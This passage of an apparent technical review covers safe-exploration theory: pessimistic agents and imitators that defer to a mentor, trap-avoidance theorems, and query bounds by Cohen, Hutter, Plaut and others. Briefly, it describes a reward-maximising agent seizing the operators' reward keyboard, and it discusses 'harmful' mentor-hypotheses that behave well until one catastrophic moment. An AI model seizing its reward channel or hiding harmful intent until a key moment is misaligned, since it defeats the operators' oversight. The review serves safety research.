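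The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the mentor's policy stays better than the agent's by some fixed margin at infinitely many steps. The true world and the mentor's true policy never lose all their probability, so the agent keeps drawing them and deferring, sometimes for many steps in a row. During these stretches it sees what happens when the mentor acts, and the world-models that remain plausible come to predict this correctly. Once they are right about the next *k* steps, pessimism no longer makes the agent underestimate the mentor's advantage within those steps. If the margin came from those steps, the agent would already have switched to the mentor's behaviour, so it must come from rewards more than *k* steps away. But the same argument works for every *k*, and with discounting, rewards far enough away are worth less than the margin.

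Like asymptotic optimality, these results don't protect against traps, because once the agent is in Hell, the mentor can do no better there.

They also set no deadline. Rohin Shah wrote in his Alignment Newsletter summary, posted as a comment on michaelcohen's post, that the agent asks finitely many times, but the theorem shows only that the query probability falls to zero. The queries can still go on forever, as they do if the probability at step *t* is 1/√*t* (about 2,000 queries in the first million steps) or 1/ln *t* (about 79,000). Cohen and Hutter would have preferred a finite-time bound, but traps make regret bounds impossible in environments this general, and they knew of no other finite bound on performance.

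### A twin world in which reward stops

Protection against traps comes from a separate result, the Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem. An event *E* is any set of histories that end with an action, and it happens when the agent's history enters that set. For example, *E* could contain every history in which someone has just pressed a certain button. Let *w* be the prior weight of the true world. The true world has a twin, which is identical until *E* happens and gives no reward ever after. Let *c* be the twin's prior weight divided by *w*. (The paper writes this ratio as *c* with a subscript *E*, because it is different for each event.) Then

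probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (*c* × *w*).

The guarantee covers the agent's whole lifetime and excludes only cases in which the mentor chooses the action that causes *E*.

1. Until *E* happens, the twin and the true world make identical predictions. No observation can favour one over the other, so the twin's probability stays at *c* times that of the true world.
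2. The world-models that the agent ignores have a combined probability below 1 − β. As long as the twin's probability is above 1 − β, the agent has to consider it.
3. In the twin, any policy that causes *E* immediately has a value of 0, so its pessimistic value is also 0. The agent prefers any policy with a positive pessimistic value, and if there is none, it defers.
4. The protection can therefore fail only if misleading observations push the twin's probability down to 1 − β. For this, the true world's probability has to fall from *w* to (1 − β)/*c*. The chance that the probability of the truth ever falls to 1/*m* of its starting level is at most 1/*m*, for the same reason that a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1/*m* chance of ever multiplying a stake by *m*. Substituting the fall in question gives the theorem.

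The theorem's guarantee requires a very pessimistic agent. If *c* × *w* is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires 1 − β to be at most 1% of that, or one hundred-millionth. An agent with β = 0.95 has no guarantee at all. Even one in a million is generous. If the prior halves a world-model's weight for every extra bit in its shortest program, a common choice in this field, a program of only about 20 bits has a weight of one in a million. Every ten bits beyond that shrink the permitted 1 − β by a factor of about a thousand.

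Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could choose the first *N* actions, and the designer could treat the agent's beliefs after that as its prior. This could make *w* large, but it cannot raise *c*, because the twin also fits everything the mentor does without causing *E*. Even if *w* rose to ½, β would still have to be within five billionths of 1 for an event with *c* equal to one in a million. More complicated events have smaller *c*, so β would have to be even closer to 1.

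### Catastrophes that nobody has described

The designer doesn't have to tell the agent what *E* is. The agent's list contains every world-model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. A program for the twin only has to run the true world and check at each step whether *E* has happened. If the check is easy enough, the twin is also within the limits and therefore on the list, and the same is true for every other event that is easy enough to check. The designer therefore needs only an upper limit on how hard the catastrophe is to compute. The forum post gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead", which nobody knows how to define formally.

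The theorem also covers disasters that nobody would notice at first, because taking an action that will probably lead to a disaster later is itself an event, and it happens as soon as the agent acts. But as Cohen points out, predicting a disaster can take much more computation than recognising one, so the designer may need to allow a larger class of world-models.

Because the guarantee works without a definition of "bad", it applies equally to good events. An agent with a high enough β would leave any unprecedented event to the mentor, whether it is the first successful treatment for a disease or the first accident of a new kind. Shah doubted that a method that ignores values in this way could rule out every catastrophe and still be useful. Cohen had already conceded in the post that at a safe level of pessimism, the agent "might never learn to be particularly superhuman".

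The guarantee also covers only one event at a time. If the agent has a 99% chance of avoiding each of a hundred catastrophes, its chance of avoiding all of them could still be zero. A designer can treat "any of these hundred" as a single event, but then has to use the *c* for that event. The guarantee no longer applies once *E* has happened, even if the mentor caused it.

Taking an action the mentor would never take is an event the mentor never causes. If this event is easy enough to compute, the chance that the pessimistic agent ever causes it falls to zero as β approaches 1. Kosoy's agent gets similar protection by acting only in ways the mentor might. Neither agent has to copy the mentor, and even a very pessimistic agent can choose differently among the actions the mentor might take.

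Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that much less pessimism might prevent one specific disaster. Suppose operators reward an agent by typing numbers on a keyboard, and two world-models fit the agent's experience equally well. In the first, reward depends on how satisfied the operators are; in the second, it depends on which keys someone presses. An ordinary reward-maximising agent might find it worthwhile to seize the keyboard to test the second model. A pessimistic agent that considers both models judges this plan by the first, which predicts dissatisfied operators and a lower reward. The agent needs only enough pessimism to keep the first model in its set. Cohen and Hutter say the argument is not conclusive, and it depends on the first model staying plausible.

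### An imitator that underestimates

If a safe pessimistic agent barely outperforms its mentor, a designer might prefer an agent that imitates the mentor. Cohen and Hutter acknowledged that an imitator could also be expected to reach the mentor's level while querying the mentor less and less. They argued informally that a pessimistic agent would do better, because people often miss patterns that are 99% certain given what they have seen.

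Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) designed such an imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It receives no rewards and acts in an environment that never resets. It is meant to make events unfold much as they would have if the mentor had been acting all along.

The imitator has a list of mentor-models, again with prior weights, and updates their probabilities only when it sees the mentor act. It treats a model as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. The designer sets α, and a smaller α lets more models count as plausible.

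The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the mentor with the remaining probability.

Suppose there are two actions and two plausible models. One model gives the actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the other gives them 50% each. The minimum probabilities for the two actions are 50% and 30%, which leaves a 20% chance that the imitator queries the mentor. In Heaven or Hell, one model always picks action 1 and the other always picks action 2. Both minimums are zero, so the imitator is certain to query.

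Underestimating every action in this way keeps the imitator's behavior close to the mentor's. If the 70–30 model is true, the imitator takes the second action by itself 30% of the time. It asks the mentor another 20% of the time, and the mentor chooses the second action in 30% of those cases, which adds 6%. The total is 36%, or 1.2 times the mentor's own 30%. In general, if the true model is among the plausible ones and the query probability is θ, no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be under the mentor. An action the mentor would never take therefore has a probability of zero.

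### Bounds on queries and on unlikely events

Let *w* now stand for the prior weight of the mentor's true policy. The chance that this policy ever drops out of the plausible set is at most α/*w*, so a designer who wants the protection to last has to set α well below *w*.

A smaller α also means more queries. With *A* actions, let

*S* = *A* × (24/*w* + 12) / α³.

Let θ be the imitator's query probability at a given step. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θ³ over the imitator's whole life is at most *S*. Because this sum is finite, the query probability must become small. The bound also implies that the expected number of queries in the first *T* steps is at most *S*^⅓ × *T*^⅔, which is sublinear. The bound uses the cube of θ because the imitator learns about the mentor only when it asks. The proof limits the total squared disagreement between models on the steps where the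 mentor acts. The squared disagreement contributes two factors of θ, and the third is the probability that the mentor acts.

Unlike the pessimistic agent's performance results, these hold at finite times. They are also the basis for the theorem on unlikely events. Let *p* be the probability that some bad event happens within *T* steps if the mentor does all the acting. Let *q* be the probability that it happens when the imitator is running and the true policy stays in the plausible set. The environment and the mentor must respond in the same way whether the imitator or the mentor chose an action. Then the theorem amounts to

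*q* × exp( −(*S* × *T*² / *q*)^⅓ ) ≤ *p*.

As *p* approaches zero, *q* must also approach zero. Intuitively, each step multiplies the probability of a history by at most 1 + θ, and the θs shrink over time.

The bound is extremely weak for events of ordinary probability. With two actions, ten equally likely mentor-models, α = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the mentor's probability *p* has to be below about 10 to the power −1.6 million to guarantee that *q* is below 1%. The theorem is useful mainly for things the mentor would never do. For these, *q* is exactly zero, and the imitator's total risk is at most α/*w*, which is 1% in this example.

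### A travel agency with fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a small simulation. The mentor works at an expensive travel agency and tells a restaurant team what each of three clients wants for the evening. Each recommendation specifies whether the restaurant should have each of four features: plenty of vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and a photogenic setting. The mentor decides by intuition and varies the choices. For each client, the mentor requests each feature with a fixed probability of one third, two thirds or 1.

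Losing a client is irreversible. A client leaves when the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the right one. If a client always wants a restaurant with a Michelin star, recommending a single restaurant without one is enough to lose that client.

The imitator started with 3¹², or 531,441, possible mentors and used an α of 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the mentor for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever left. A client needs a recommendation on three steps out of eight, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of the roughly 12,300 requests in each run.

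At step 1,000 of one run, the plausible models assigned one recommendation probabilities from 11% to 44%. The imitator used the lowest, so it chose that recommendation on its own with a probability of 11%.

The imitator did far better here than the theorem guarantees. If all the possible mentors start with equal weight, *S* is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, and the theorem's limit on queries exceeds the number of steps in any run shorter than that. But the simulation also satisfies the theorem's main assumption by design, because the true mentor is one of the 531,441 possible mentors. That set doesn't include, for example, a mentor whose tastes change with the season.

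### Hypotheses that go wrong only once

The bound and the simulation result are far apart, and real cases could be closer to either. Commenters discussed this on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), the forum post in which Cohen announced the imitator. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the work on learning from comparisons of clips, worried about hypotheses that predict the mentor perfectly until one important moment and then make a catastrophic prediction.

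Suppose there are *N* equally likely hypotheses, and all but the true one go wrong exactly once, each at a different step. Each query then eliminates only one hypothesis, so the imitator may need about *N* queries. Cohen agreed that no better bound is possible in this case but thought the case far-fetched. Almost any real observation, such as a paragraph of text, would rule out at least half of the hypotheses, and as long as that continues, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of *N*.

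Christiano accepted that this would hold for a while, but not for hypotheses competent enough to go wrong very rarely. If a model of the mentor takes a trillion bits to describe, he would not be surprised if the correct model took 100 bits more than a harmful one. The harmful model would then start with 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the correct one, so there could be about 10³⁰ harmful hypotheses that are each as likely as the truth. Cohen's best guess was that the correct model would be shorter, because a harmful model has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it.

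Kosoy sketched a rule that lets the agent ask less often when the mentor always chooses predictably between two actions. The designer supplies a lower limit δ on the prior weight of the truth and an upper limit ε on the combined weight of all harmful hypotheses. The agent adds up the prior weight behind each action, counting only hypotheses that have never been wrong. It acts without asking if one action leads by more than ε, because the harmful hypotheses together don't have enough weight to produce such a lead. Christiano agreed that this settled the number of queries for a predictable mentor. The remaining difficulty was the ratio ε/δ, which nobody in the exchange had a way to measure and which Christiano thought could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

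### What the two designs cost

Neither design can run as described unless its list of hypotheses is very simple. The pessimistic agent must update a probability for each world-model and then plan against the worst of them. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm examines every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to its planning horizon. With γ = 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. Even with only two actions, two observations and two reward levels, the number of sequences is 8⁴⁵⁹, which has 415 digits.

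Approximations might be possible, but the theorems would not automatically apply to them. Cohen suggests replacing the search over worlds with an adversary, a second program that looks for a simple world-model that fits the past but in which the agent's plan turns out badly. The agent's safety would then be limited by the adversary's ability to find such models. In the doctoral thesis *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, Cohen (2023) notes that both designs need more efficient ways to measure uncertainty, and develops a faster version of the Gaussian process, a standard statistical method.

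In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose using the imitator as the reference policy that a reward-seeking agent must stay close to. They say they cannot yet test this because the imitator is intractable.

Both designs also need the true hypothesis to be on the agent's list from the start. Cohen and Hutter make this easy to satisfy by allowing a vast list of computable worlds. But the more hypotheses there are, the less prior weight is left for the true one. The pessimistic agent then needs a β even closer to 1, and the imitator needs a smaller α, which means more queries. If α shrinks in proportion to *w*, then *S* grows as the fourth power of 1/*w*, so halving *w* multiplies *S* by about 16 and the bound on queries by about 2.5. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence on *w* a weakness of their approach, and they offer no general method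 for estimating *w* when setting α. They also consider it unrealistic in many settings to assume that the true hypothesis is on the list, because a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly.

The later paper *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same basic idea to judging proposed actions instead of asking for a demonstration. The method multiplies the current probability of each theory of the world by the probability of harm that theory predicts. It then takes its risk estimate from the theory with the highest product. Suppose one theory has a probability of 90% and predicts a 1% risk, while another has a probability of 10% and predicts a 50% risk. The products are 0.9% and 5%, so the estimated risk is 50%, and a guardrail would probably block the action. With enough independent data, this estimate is at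 least as high as the true risk. The method still requires some prior weight on the true theory, enough computing power to approximate the probabilities, and a source of data about harm.

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, avoid the enormous list of hypotheses. Their imitator learns from demonstrations in one environment and then acts in another, where the same actions may have different consequences. It compares its choices with those of a small set of validator policies and stops when it can't act reliably. The set's size doesn't depend on how long the task lasts or how many policies the imitator might have to consider. But the designer must supply records of the states the mentor passes through in the new environment, and the guarantee covers only what the imitator does before it stops.

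## How many queries safety requires

Cohen's agents rely on a list of hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues instead assume that a mentor's advice about one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Their conference paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (final version 2025), proves that this assumption alone doesn't make rare queries safe, and then gives extra conditions that do. Their 2026 journal paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extends the positive result to MDPs with traps.

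### Survival as the only goal

In the conference paper's model, the agent sees a state at each of *T* steps and either takes an action or queries the mentor. Each action's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step if none has happened so far. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout, which the agent tries to maximize.

Small risks add up over many steps. An agent that is 99.9% safe on each step has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. To survive a million steps with 99% probability, it has to keep its average risk per step to about one in 100 million.

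Regret here is the logarithm of the mentor's product minus the logarithm of the agent's, averaged over chance. If the mentor has a 99% chance of survival and the agent has a 98% chance, the regret is about 0.01. Without the logarithms, the standard would be too easy to meet if the mentor's own chance of survival fell towards zero, because the difference between the two products would vanish however badly the agent did. With the logarithms, the mentor must have at least some fixed chance of avoiding catastrophe on every step. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that perhaps nobody should build an application for which no such mentor exists.

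The goal in this model is subconstant regret, meaning that the *total* regret tends to zero as the horizon *T* grows. Sublinear regret is too weak a goal. An agent that takes a risk of 1/√*T* on every step has an average risk that tends to zero, but over 10,000 steps it takes a 1% risk each time, and its chance of surviving is less than one in 10⁴³. Subconstant regret is possible only because the agent knows *T* in advance and is more careful when *T* is larger, as Kosoy's agent is.

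The agent never observes its payoffs, so it learns only from the mentor's actions. Similarly, a driver who overtakes on a blind bend and gets home safely learns very little about how likely a crash was.

### Local generalization

For advice to carry over between states, the agent needs some notion of distance. Suppose that *n* numbers describe each state, so that a state is a point in *n*-dimensional space. Write *m*(*x*) for the mentor's action in state *x*, and μ(*x*, *a*) for the payoff of action *a* there. Local generalization is the assumption that, for some constant *L* and every pair of states *x* and *y*,

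| μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*y*)) | ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *y*).

The left-hand side compares the effects, in state *x*, of the action the mentor would choose there and the action the mentor chose in *y*. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If it is safe to ignore a 3 mm spot, it is probably safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location. With *L* equal to 0.01 per millimetre, copying the decision from the first spot to the second adds at most 0.001 to the risk.

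The assumption can fail if the numbers describe the situation badly. Suppose the danger rises sharply at 3 mm. Then the two spots are not similar, and a good description would place them far apart. The agent needs to measure the distance from the current state to the nearest relevant earlier one, though it doesn't need to know *L* or construct the description itself. In practice it would need a reliable detector of unfamiliar states, which is hard to build.

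Some assumption like local generalization is necessary. Suppose a single wrong action is fatal, and the mentor takes action 1 on one short stretch of a line and action 2 everywhere else. This policy is very simple, but the agent doesn't know where the stretch is. If it rarely asks, it will probably never ask inside the stretch. It will then either take action 2 there or try action 1 somewhere else, and both are fatal. Plaut and colleagues prove that, without local generalization, the chance of such a mistake tends to 1 for any agent with sublinear queries.

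### Why rare queries can still be fatal

Local generalization limits the harm from each mistake but not the number of mistakes. The conference paper uses this gap to prove its impossibility theorem, constructing an environment in which advice about one place is useless almost everywhere else.

1. Divide the line from 0 to 1 into *f* equal sections. In each one, toss a coin to decide which of two actions is perfectly safe. At each step, the state is a random point on the line.
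2. Make the other action as dangerous as local generalization allows. Its payoff is 1 at both ends of the section and falls to 1 − *L*/(2*f*) in the middle, with an average of 1 − *L*/(4*f*). Both actions are safe at the boundaries, so each section can have its own coin toss without breaking the assumption.
3. A query tells the agent the safe action in that section and nothing about any other. If the number of queries *Q* is much smaller than *f*, most sections never get a query. There the agent has to guess, and it is wrong about half the time.
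4. Over *T* steps, the agent makes about *T*/2 wrong guesses, with a total risk of about *LT*/(8*f*).

The number of sections, *f*, has to be between the number of queries, *Q*, and the number of steps, *T*. If there are fewer sections than queries, the agent could ask once in each and act safely from then on. If there are as many sections as steps, each mistake is so mild that the total risk is only about *L*/8. Plaut and colleagues use the geometric mean, *f* = √(*QT*), which makes the total risk about (*L*/8) × √(*T*/*Q*). This grows without limit as *T* increases if the number of queries is sublinear in *T*.

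Suppose *L* is 1 and the agent makes *T*^⅔ queries. Over a million steps, it makes 10,000 queries, the line has 100,000 sections, and the agent's chance of survival is about 32%. That chance falls to about 2% over a billion steps, with a million queries, and to about four in a million over a trillion steps, with 100 million queries. These figures are based on the paper's informal estimate. The full proof has a much smaller constant, about 1/256 instead of 1/8, so it guarantees near-certain catastrophe only over longer horizons.

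The theorem doesn't depend on a bad mentor or a hostile opponent, because the mentor in this environment never causes a catastrophe, the states are random, and the payoffs never change. But it needs a new environment for each horizon, and the safe action must switch back and forth across the states more often as *T* grows. Few real mentors have policies like this. A radiologist might treat small and large spots differently, but would not reverse the decision tens of thousands of times as spot size goes from 3 mm to 4 mm.

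### Mentors whose policies are simple enough to learn

The conditions that make safety possible limit how complicated the mentor's policy can be. The agent knows a set of policies, called the policy class, that includes the mentor's. The class can be infinite, but it has to be simple by one of two measures, both of which apply to choices between two actions.

The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of a policy class is the largest number of states on which its policies can produce every combination of actions. For example, policies of the form "operate if the spot is larger than some cutoff" have a VC dimension of 1. For a single spot, one cutoff leads to operating and another to leaving it alone, but for two spots of different sizes, no cutoff leads to operating on the smaller one and leaving the larger one. In the impossibility proof, the mentor's actions can form any combination across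 the *f* sections, so the VC dimension grows with the horizon.

The Littlestone dimension is the most mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner by choosing the states one at a time, even if the learner finds out the right action after each state. For a list of *N* policies, it is at most log₂ *N*. A learner that follows the majority of the policies that have been right so far eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so with 1,024 policies it makes at most ten mistakes.

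With cutoff policies, however, the opponent can force mistakes forever. The opponent picks the midpoint of the range that could still contain the cutoff, waits for the learner to choose, and declares the choice wrong. Half the range remains, so the opponent can do the same again. The class of cutoff policies therefore has infinite Littlestone dimension, even though its VC dimension is 1.

The trick requires the opponent to choose states with unlimited precision, which smooth inputs prevent. The opponent may choose only a probability distribution over states, and no set of states may be more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under a fixed baseline, such as a uniform distribution. With σ = 0.01 and a uniform baseline, a state has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling in a range that covers a millionth of the space, so the opponent can't keep placing states in the shrinking range around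 the cutoff.

Plaut and colleagues prove that rare queries are enough if the policy class has finite Littlestone dimension, or if it has finite VC dimension and the inputs are smooth. Both conditions are standard in online learning without catastrophic mistakes. Adding a mentor and local generalization makes the same classes learnable when mistakes can also be catastrophic.

The conference paper leaves open whether finite VC dimension is enough against an unrestricted opponent, but it shows that cutoff policies, at least, are learnable. Its algorithm for these policies divides a line into short intervals. It asks the mentor the first time a state falls into an interval and repeats the mentor's action there afterwards. If an interval comes up often, the algorithm splits it in two and asks again in any half that has no query yet, so the extra queries go where the agent could lose the most.

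The bounds for this algorithm have no hidden constants. Over a million steps on a line of length 1, with *L* = 1 and a perfectly safe mentor that has a single cutoff, the agent makes at most about 158,000 queries and its total risk of catastrophe is at most 0.4% if the first intervals are about 1/31,600 long.

### Follow a learned policy and ask when a state is unfamiliar

The general algorithm combines an ordinary learner with a check for unfamiliar states. The version in the journal paper works as follows for two actions.

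1. The agent has a finite list of policies that approximates the policy class, with a weight for each. It draws a policy at random according to the weights and considers the action that this policy recommends.
2. Among the stored states in which the mentor took that same action, the agent finds the nearest one. If it is more than a distance ε away, or if there is none, the agent queries the mentor, follows the answer and stores it.
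3. Otherwise the agent takes the recommended action.
4. Independently of this check, the agent asks with probability *k*/*T* what the mentor would do, and reduces the weight of every policy that disagrees. This adds about *k* queries over the whole run.

In Heaven or Hell, the agent asks on the first step because it has nothing stored. In the X-ray example, suppose the drawn policy recommends ignoring a 3.1 mm spot. The agent then looks for a spot of nearly the same size that the mentor ignored. If the mentor operated on every such spot the agent has seen, the agent asks, no matter how many there were.

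The random queries keep the number of mistakes small, and the familiarity check limits how much risk each one adds. When the agent acts alone, the mentor has already taken the same action in a situation within ε of the current one, so by local generalization the action adds at most *L*ε to the risk. The total added risk is at most *L*ε times the number of mistakes.

With one-dimensional states, a Littlestone dimension of 10 and *L* = 1, Plaut and colleagues would set *k* to about 31,600 and ε to 0.001 for a million steps. The expected number of mistakes is at most about 316, and the total added risk is at most 0.32. For ten billion steps, *k* is about 31.6 million and ε is 0.00001. The limit on expected mistakes is ten times higher, but each mistake adds at most a hundredth as much risk, so the limit on total added risk falls to 0.032.

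When there are more than two actions, the agent runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each action to learn whether the mentor would take it. This multiplies the bounds by the number of actions.

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. With a VC dimension of 10, one-dimensional states and a million steps, the conference version's list could contain up to about 10⁵⁶ policies, and the agent would have to go through all of them. The researchers suggest that existing techniques could avoid writing out the list.

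### Three reductions to decision processes with traps

An agent may avoid catastrophe yet achieve nothing else. The conference paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in an MDP with traps while keeping both its regret and its number of queries sublinear. The journal paper proves that this is possible under the conditions above. The proof uses three successive reductions, each turning a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one.

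The first reduction starts with an ordinary learner that finds out the right action after every step. Suppose its regret over *T* steps, measured in mistakes, is at most *R*(*T*). If the agent asks on a random selection of about *k* steps and trains the learner only on those, the learner's regret on them is at most *R*(*k*). The selection is random, so each queried step stands for *T*/*k* steps of the whole run. The regret over the whole run is therefore at most

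(*T*/*k*) × *R*(*k*).

For a policy class with Littlestone dimension *d*, *R*(*k*) is *d*. For smooth inputs and VC dimension *d*, it is roughly *d* ln *k* + 1/σ. Both results assume the mentor's policy is in the class, so that at least one policy is never wrong. Without this assumption, a typical learner's regret would be about √*k*. With *k* = 31,600 and a million steps, regret of that size would allow about 5,600 mistakes, compared with 32*d* in the Littlestone case.

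The second reduction adds the familiarity check and so turns a learner that makes few mistakes into an agent that avoids catastrophe.

The third reduction doesn't change the algorithm. Under its version of local generalization, copying the mentor's action from a similar state changes the probability of moving into any given set of states by at most *L* times the distance between the two states. One can define a payoff that tracks the risk of entering a particular set, such as all states in which a robot is wrecked. The agent never observes payoffs, so they don't affect its behavior, and the survival guarantee holds for every permitted definition at once. This keeps the agent's chance of being in *any* set of states close to the mentor's.

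The proof then splits the agent's regret in two. The first part is the difference between what the mentor's actions would earn in the states the mentor would reach and what they would earn in the states the agent reaches. The second is the difference between what the mentor's actions and the agent's actions would earn in the agent's states. Suppose the mentor would go to Heaven but the agent has gone to Hell. From then on, the second part is zero because every action in Hell earns nothing, while the first part grows by one point per step. Measuring only the second part would therefore miss the loss from entering Hell, as asymptotic optimality does.

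The resulting regret is at most about *T* times the bound on added risk. In the numerical example, this limit is 32% of the maximum reward over a million steps and about 3.2% over ten billion.

The smoothness condition is more restrictive in an MDP. If a robot's action determines its next state, that state has a probability of 1. Smoothness allows this only if the baseline also gives that state substantial probability. A guarantee for such an environment has to rely on the Littlestone condition instead.

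Maillard and colleagues (2019), in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, had already proved a regret bound for an agent that can ask for help in an MDP with traps. Their agent asks for roll-outs, which are sample sequences of what happens from the current state onward. The regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states, which is finite. It also depends on γ*, which roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be. According to Plaut and colleagues, both the regret bound and the number of roll-outs become linear in *T* in the worst case. Their own bounds still hold when irreversible actions are as bad as possible.

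A finite number of states also makes the problem easier because an agent with enough time can ask in every state. Kosoy's result also uses finite MDPs, and its query bound grows only as *T*^¼. For one-dimensional states, the journal paper's bound grows as *T*^¾, but it covers infinitely many states and doesn't require a list of possible worlds.

### The cost of more dimensions

With *n*-dimensional states, the bound on queries grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). The earlier bound in the conference paper grows as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, these come to:

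| Dimensions | Queries in a million steps, conference paper | Queries in a million steps, journal paper | Steps until the journal paper's query rate falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 534,000 | 10²² |
| 100 | 966,000 | 934,000 | 10²⁰² |

The journal paper's lower query count comes with a slightly weaker safety guarantee. In one dimension over a million steps, its bound on added risk is 0.032 up to a constant factor, compared with 0.01 in the conference paper. In ten dimensions or more, the two bounds are nearly equal.

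Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as "only barely sublinear" when *n* is large. This is because the agent has to ask in enough places to have a familiar state nearby wherever it goes. At intervals of 0.1, covering a line of length 1 takes about ten queries, while covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes about ten billion.

The algorithm partly avoids this by using a coarser standard of familiarity in higher dimensions. Over a million steps, ε is 0.001 in one dimension, 0.28 in ten and 0.87 in 100. The agent then treats quite different states as similar, and each mistake can be much worse. Even so, covering the space takes on the order of 285,000 queries in ten dimensions and 872,000 in 100, on top of the *k* random ones. In 100 dimensions, the total exceeds a million, so the bound doesn't rule out asking at every step. Doubling the range of states in every direction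 multiplies the number of queries needed to cover the space by 2ⁿ, which is 1,024 in ten dimensions.

Traps are not the only reason for this growth, because learning from similarity in many dimensions is slow even when every mistake is recoverable. Ortner and Ryabko (2012) studied infinite-state MDPs of this kind, and their regret bound has the same exponent, (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2).

The agent could need far fewer queries in practice. The proof counts how many of the states the agent visits can lie more than ε apart, allowing for states that fill the whole space. If 100 numbers describe each state but the agent's states all lie near a curve, a few thousand queries might cover them. The theorem doesn't show how often real tasks are like this.

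### What a fixed number of queries gives up

All these bounds let the number of queries grow with the horizon, but a hospital may have a doctor who can answer only 1,000 questions in total. The formula (*T*/*k*) × *R*(*k*) roughly estimates the effect of such a limit. With a Littlestone dimension of 10 and *k* = 1,000, the bound is 10*T*/1,000, so the agent may make mistakes on up to 1% of steps. With a fixed query budget, the bound grows linearly with the horizon, from 10,000 mistakes in a million steps to 100,000 in ten million. Halving the budget doubles the bound.

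The familiarity check also needs queries. Suppose the doctor can answer another 1,000 questions for it. Ignoring constants, these questions cover a line of length 1 to within 0.001, but a ten-dimensional cube only to within about 0.5. With *L* = 1, the added risk is at most ε times the number of mistakes. Keeping that risk below 10% limits the horizon to 10,000 steps in one dimension and 20 in ten dimensions. The formula is no use in ten dimensions, since the doctor could make all 20 decisions.

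These are upper bounds, and a better algorithm or an easier environment might need far fewer queries. The impossibility theorem gives evidence that many queries can be necessary, but only for mentors with very complicated policies. In the theorem's many-section environment, an agent has about a 2% chance of surviving a million steps with 1,000 queries and about a 76% chance with 100,000.

The budget *k* is also an average, not a hard limit. An agent that asks on each step with probability *k*/*T* might make 950 or 1,050 queries when *k* is 1,000. The familiarity check adds more queries whenever a new kind of state appears. A hard limit would require a rule for what to do in an unfamiliar state once the budget is used up. The agent could stop, as Goel, Pei and Wang's imitator does, but a surgeon or a driver can't always stop safely.

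### Queries with a price

Few theoretical results combine traps with a hard limit on queries or a penalty for each one. The closest recent work on penalties, *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026), studies a problem without traps. A program has to give each incoming question one of *N* labels. It can guess or take a penalty to call an expert, and it never finds out whether a guess was right.

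In the notation of *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, an expert call earns α, a correct guess β and a wrong guess γ. Regret is the shortfall from earning β every time, so a call adds β − α and a wrong guess adds β − γ. Guessing is better than calling only if the chance of being wrong is below (β − α)/(β − γ). If a call loses 1 point and a wrong guess loses 1,000, the program should call the expert unless it is at least 99.9% sure. If a call still loses 1 point but a wrong guess leads to a trap that loses a point on each of a million remaining steps, even a two-in-a-million chance of error justifies a call.

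One of their algorithms avoids estimating such small probabilities. Each question is a point in *d*-dimensional space, and each label has a hidden representative point. The right label for a question is the one whose representative is nearest. This makes each label's region convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. If three points on a flat map have the same label, so does everything in the triangle between them. The program guesses only when a question falls inside a shape formed by points known to share a label, and otherwise asks the expert.

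When the horizon is at least exponential in *d*, the algorithm's regret grows only as the *d*-th power of ln *T*. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, that is about 14 in one dimension, 190 in two, 2,600 in three and 500,000 in five. In low dimensions, regret grows far more slowly than in the work of Plaut and colleagues, because convex regions let the algorithm fill in large areas from a few examples. The questions also come independently from a fixed distribution, so the algorithm's actions can't lead it into unfamiliar situations.

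In higher dimensions, the program generally can't learn the shapes of the regions in the time available. For horizons of at most *e*ᵈ steps, Réveillard and colleagues use a second algorithm that works with the centre of each group of questions. A million steps is within this limit when there are 14 or more dimensions. If the questions form suitable clusters, the algorithm's regret is proportional to *N* ln *N*, which is about 460 for 100 labels. They also offer a compromise between the two algorithms, with an adjustable setting for how readily the program guesses, and tested their approach on real question-answering data.

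The method based on convex shapes never guesses wrong if the regions are convex and the expert is always right. Its regret then comes only from using the expert's time and doesn't depend on how bad a wrong guess would be. This would be useful in environments with traps, which the paper doesn't consider. But real decisions rarely come with a guarantee that the regions are convex, and a single exception could be a trap.

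### Data collected in advance

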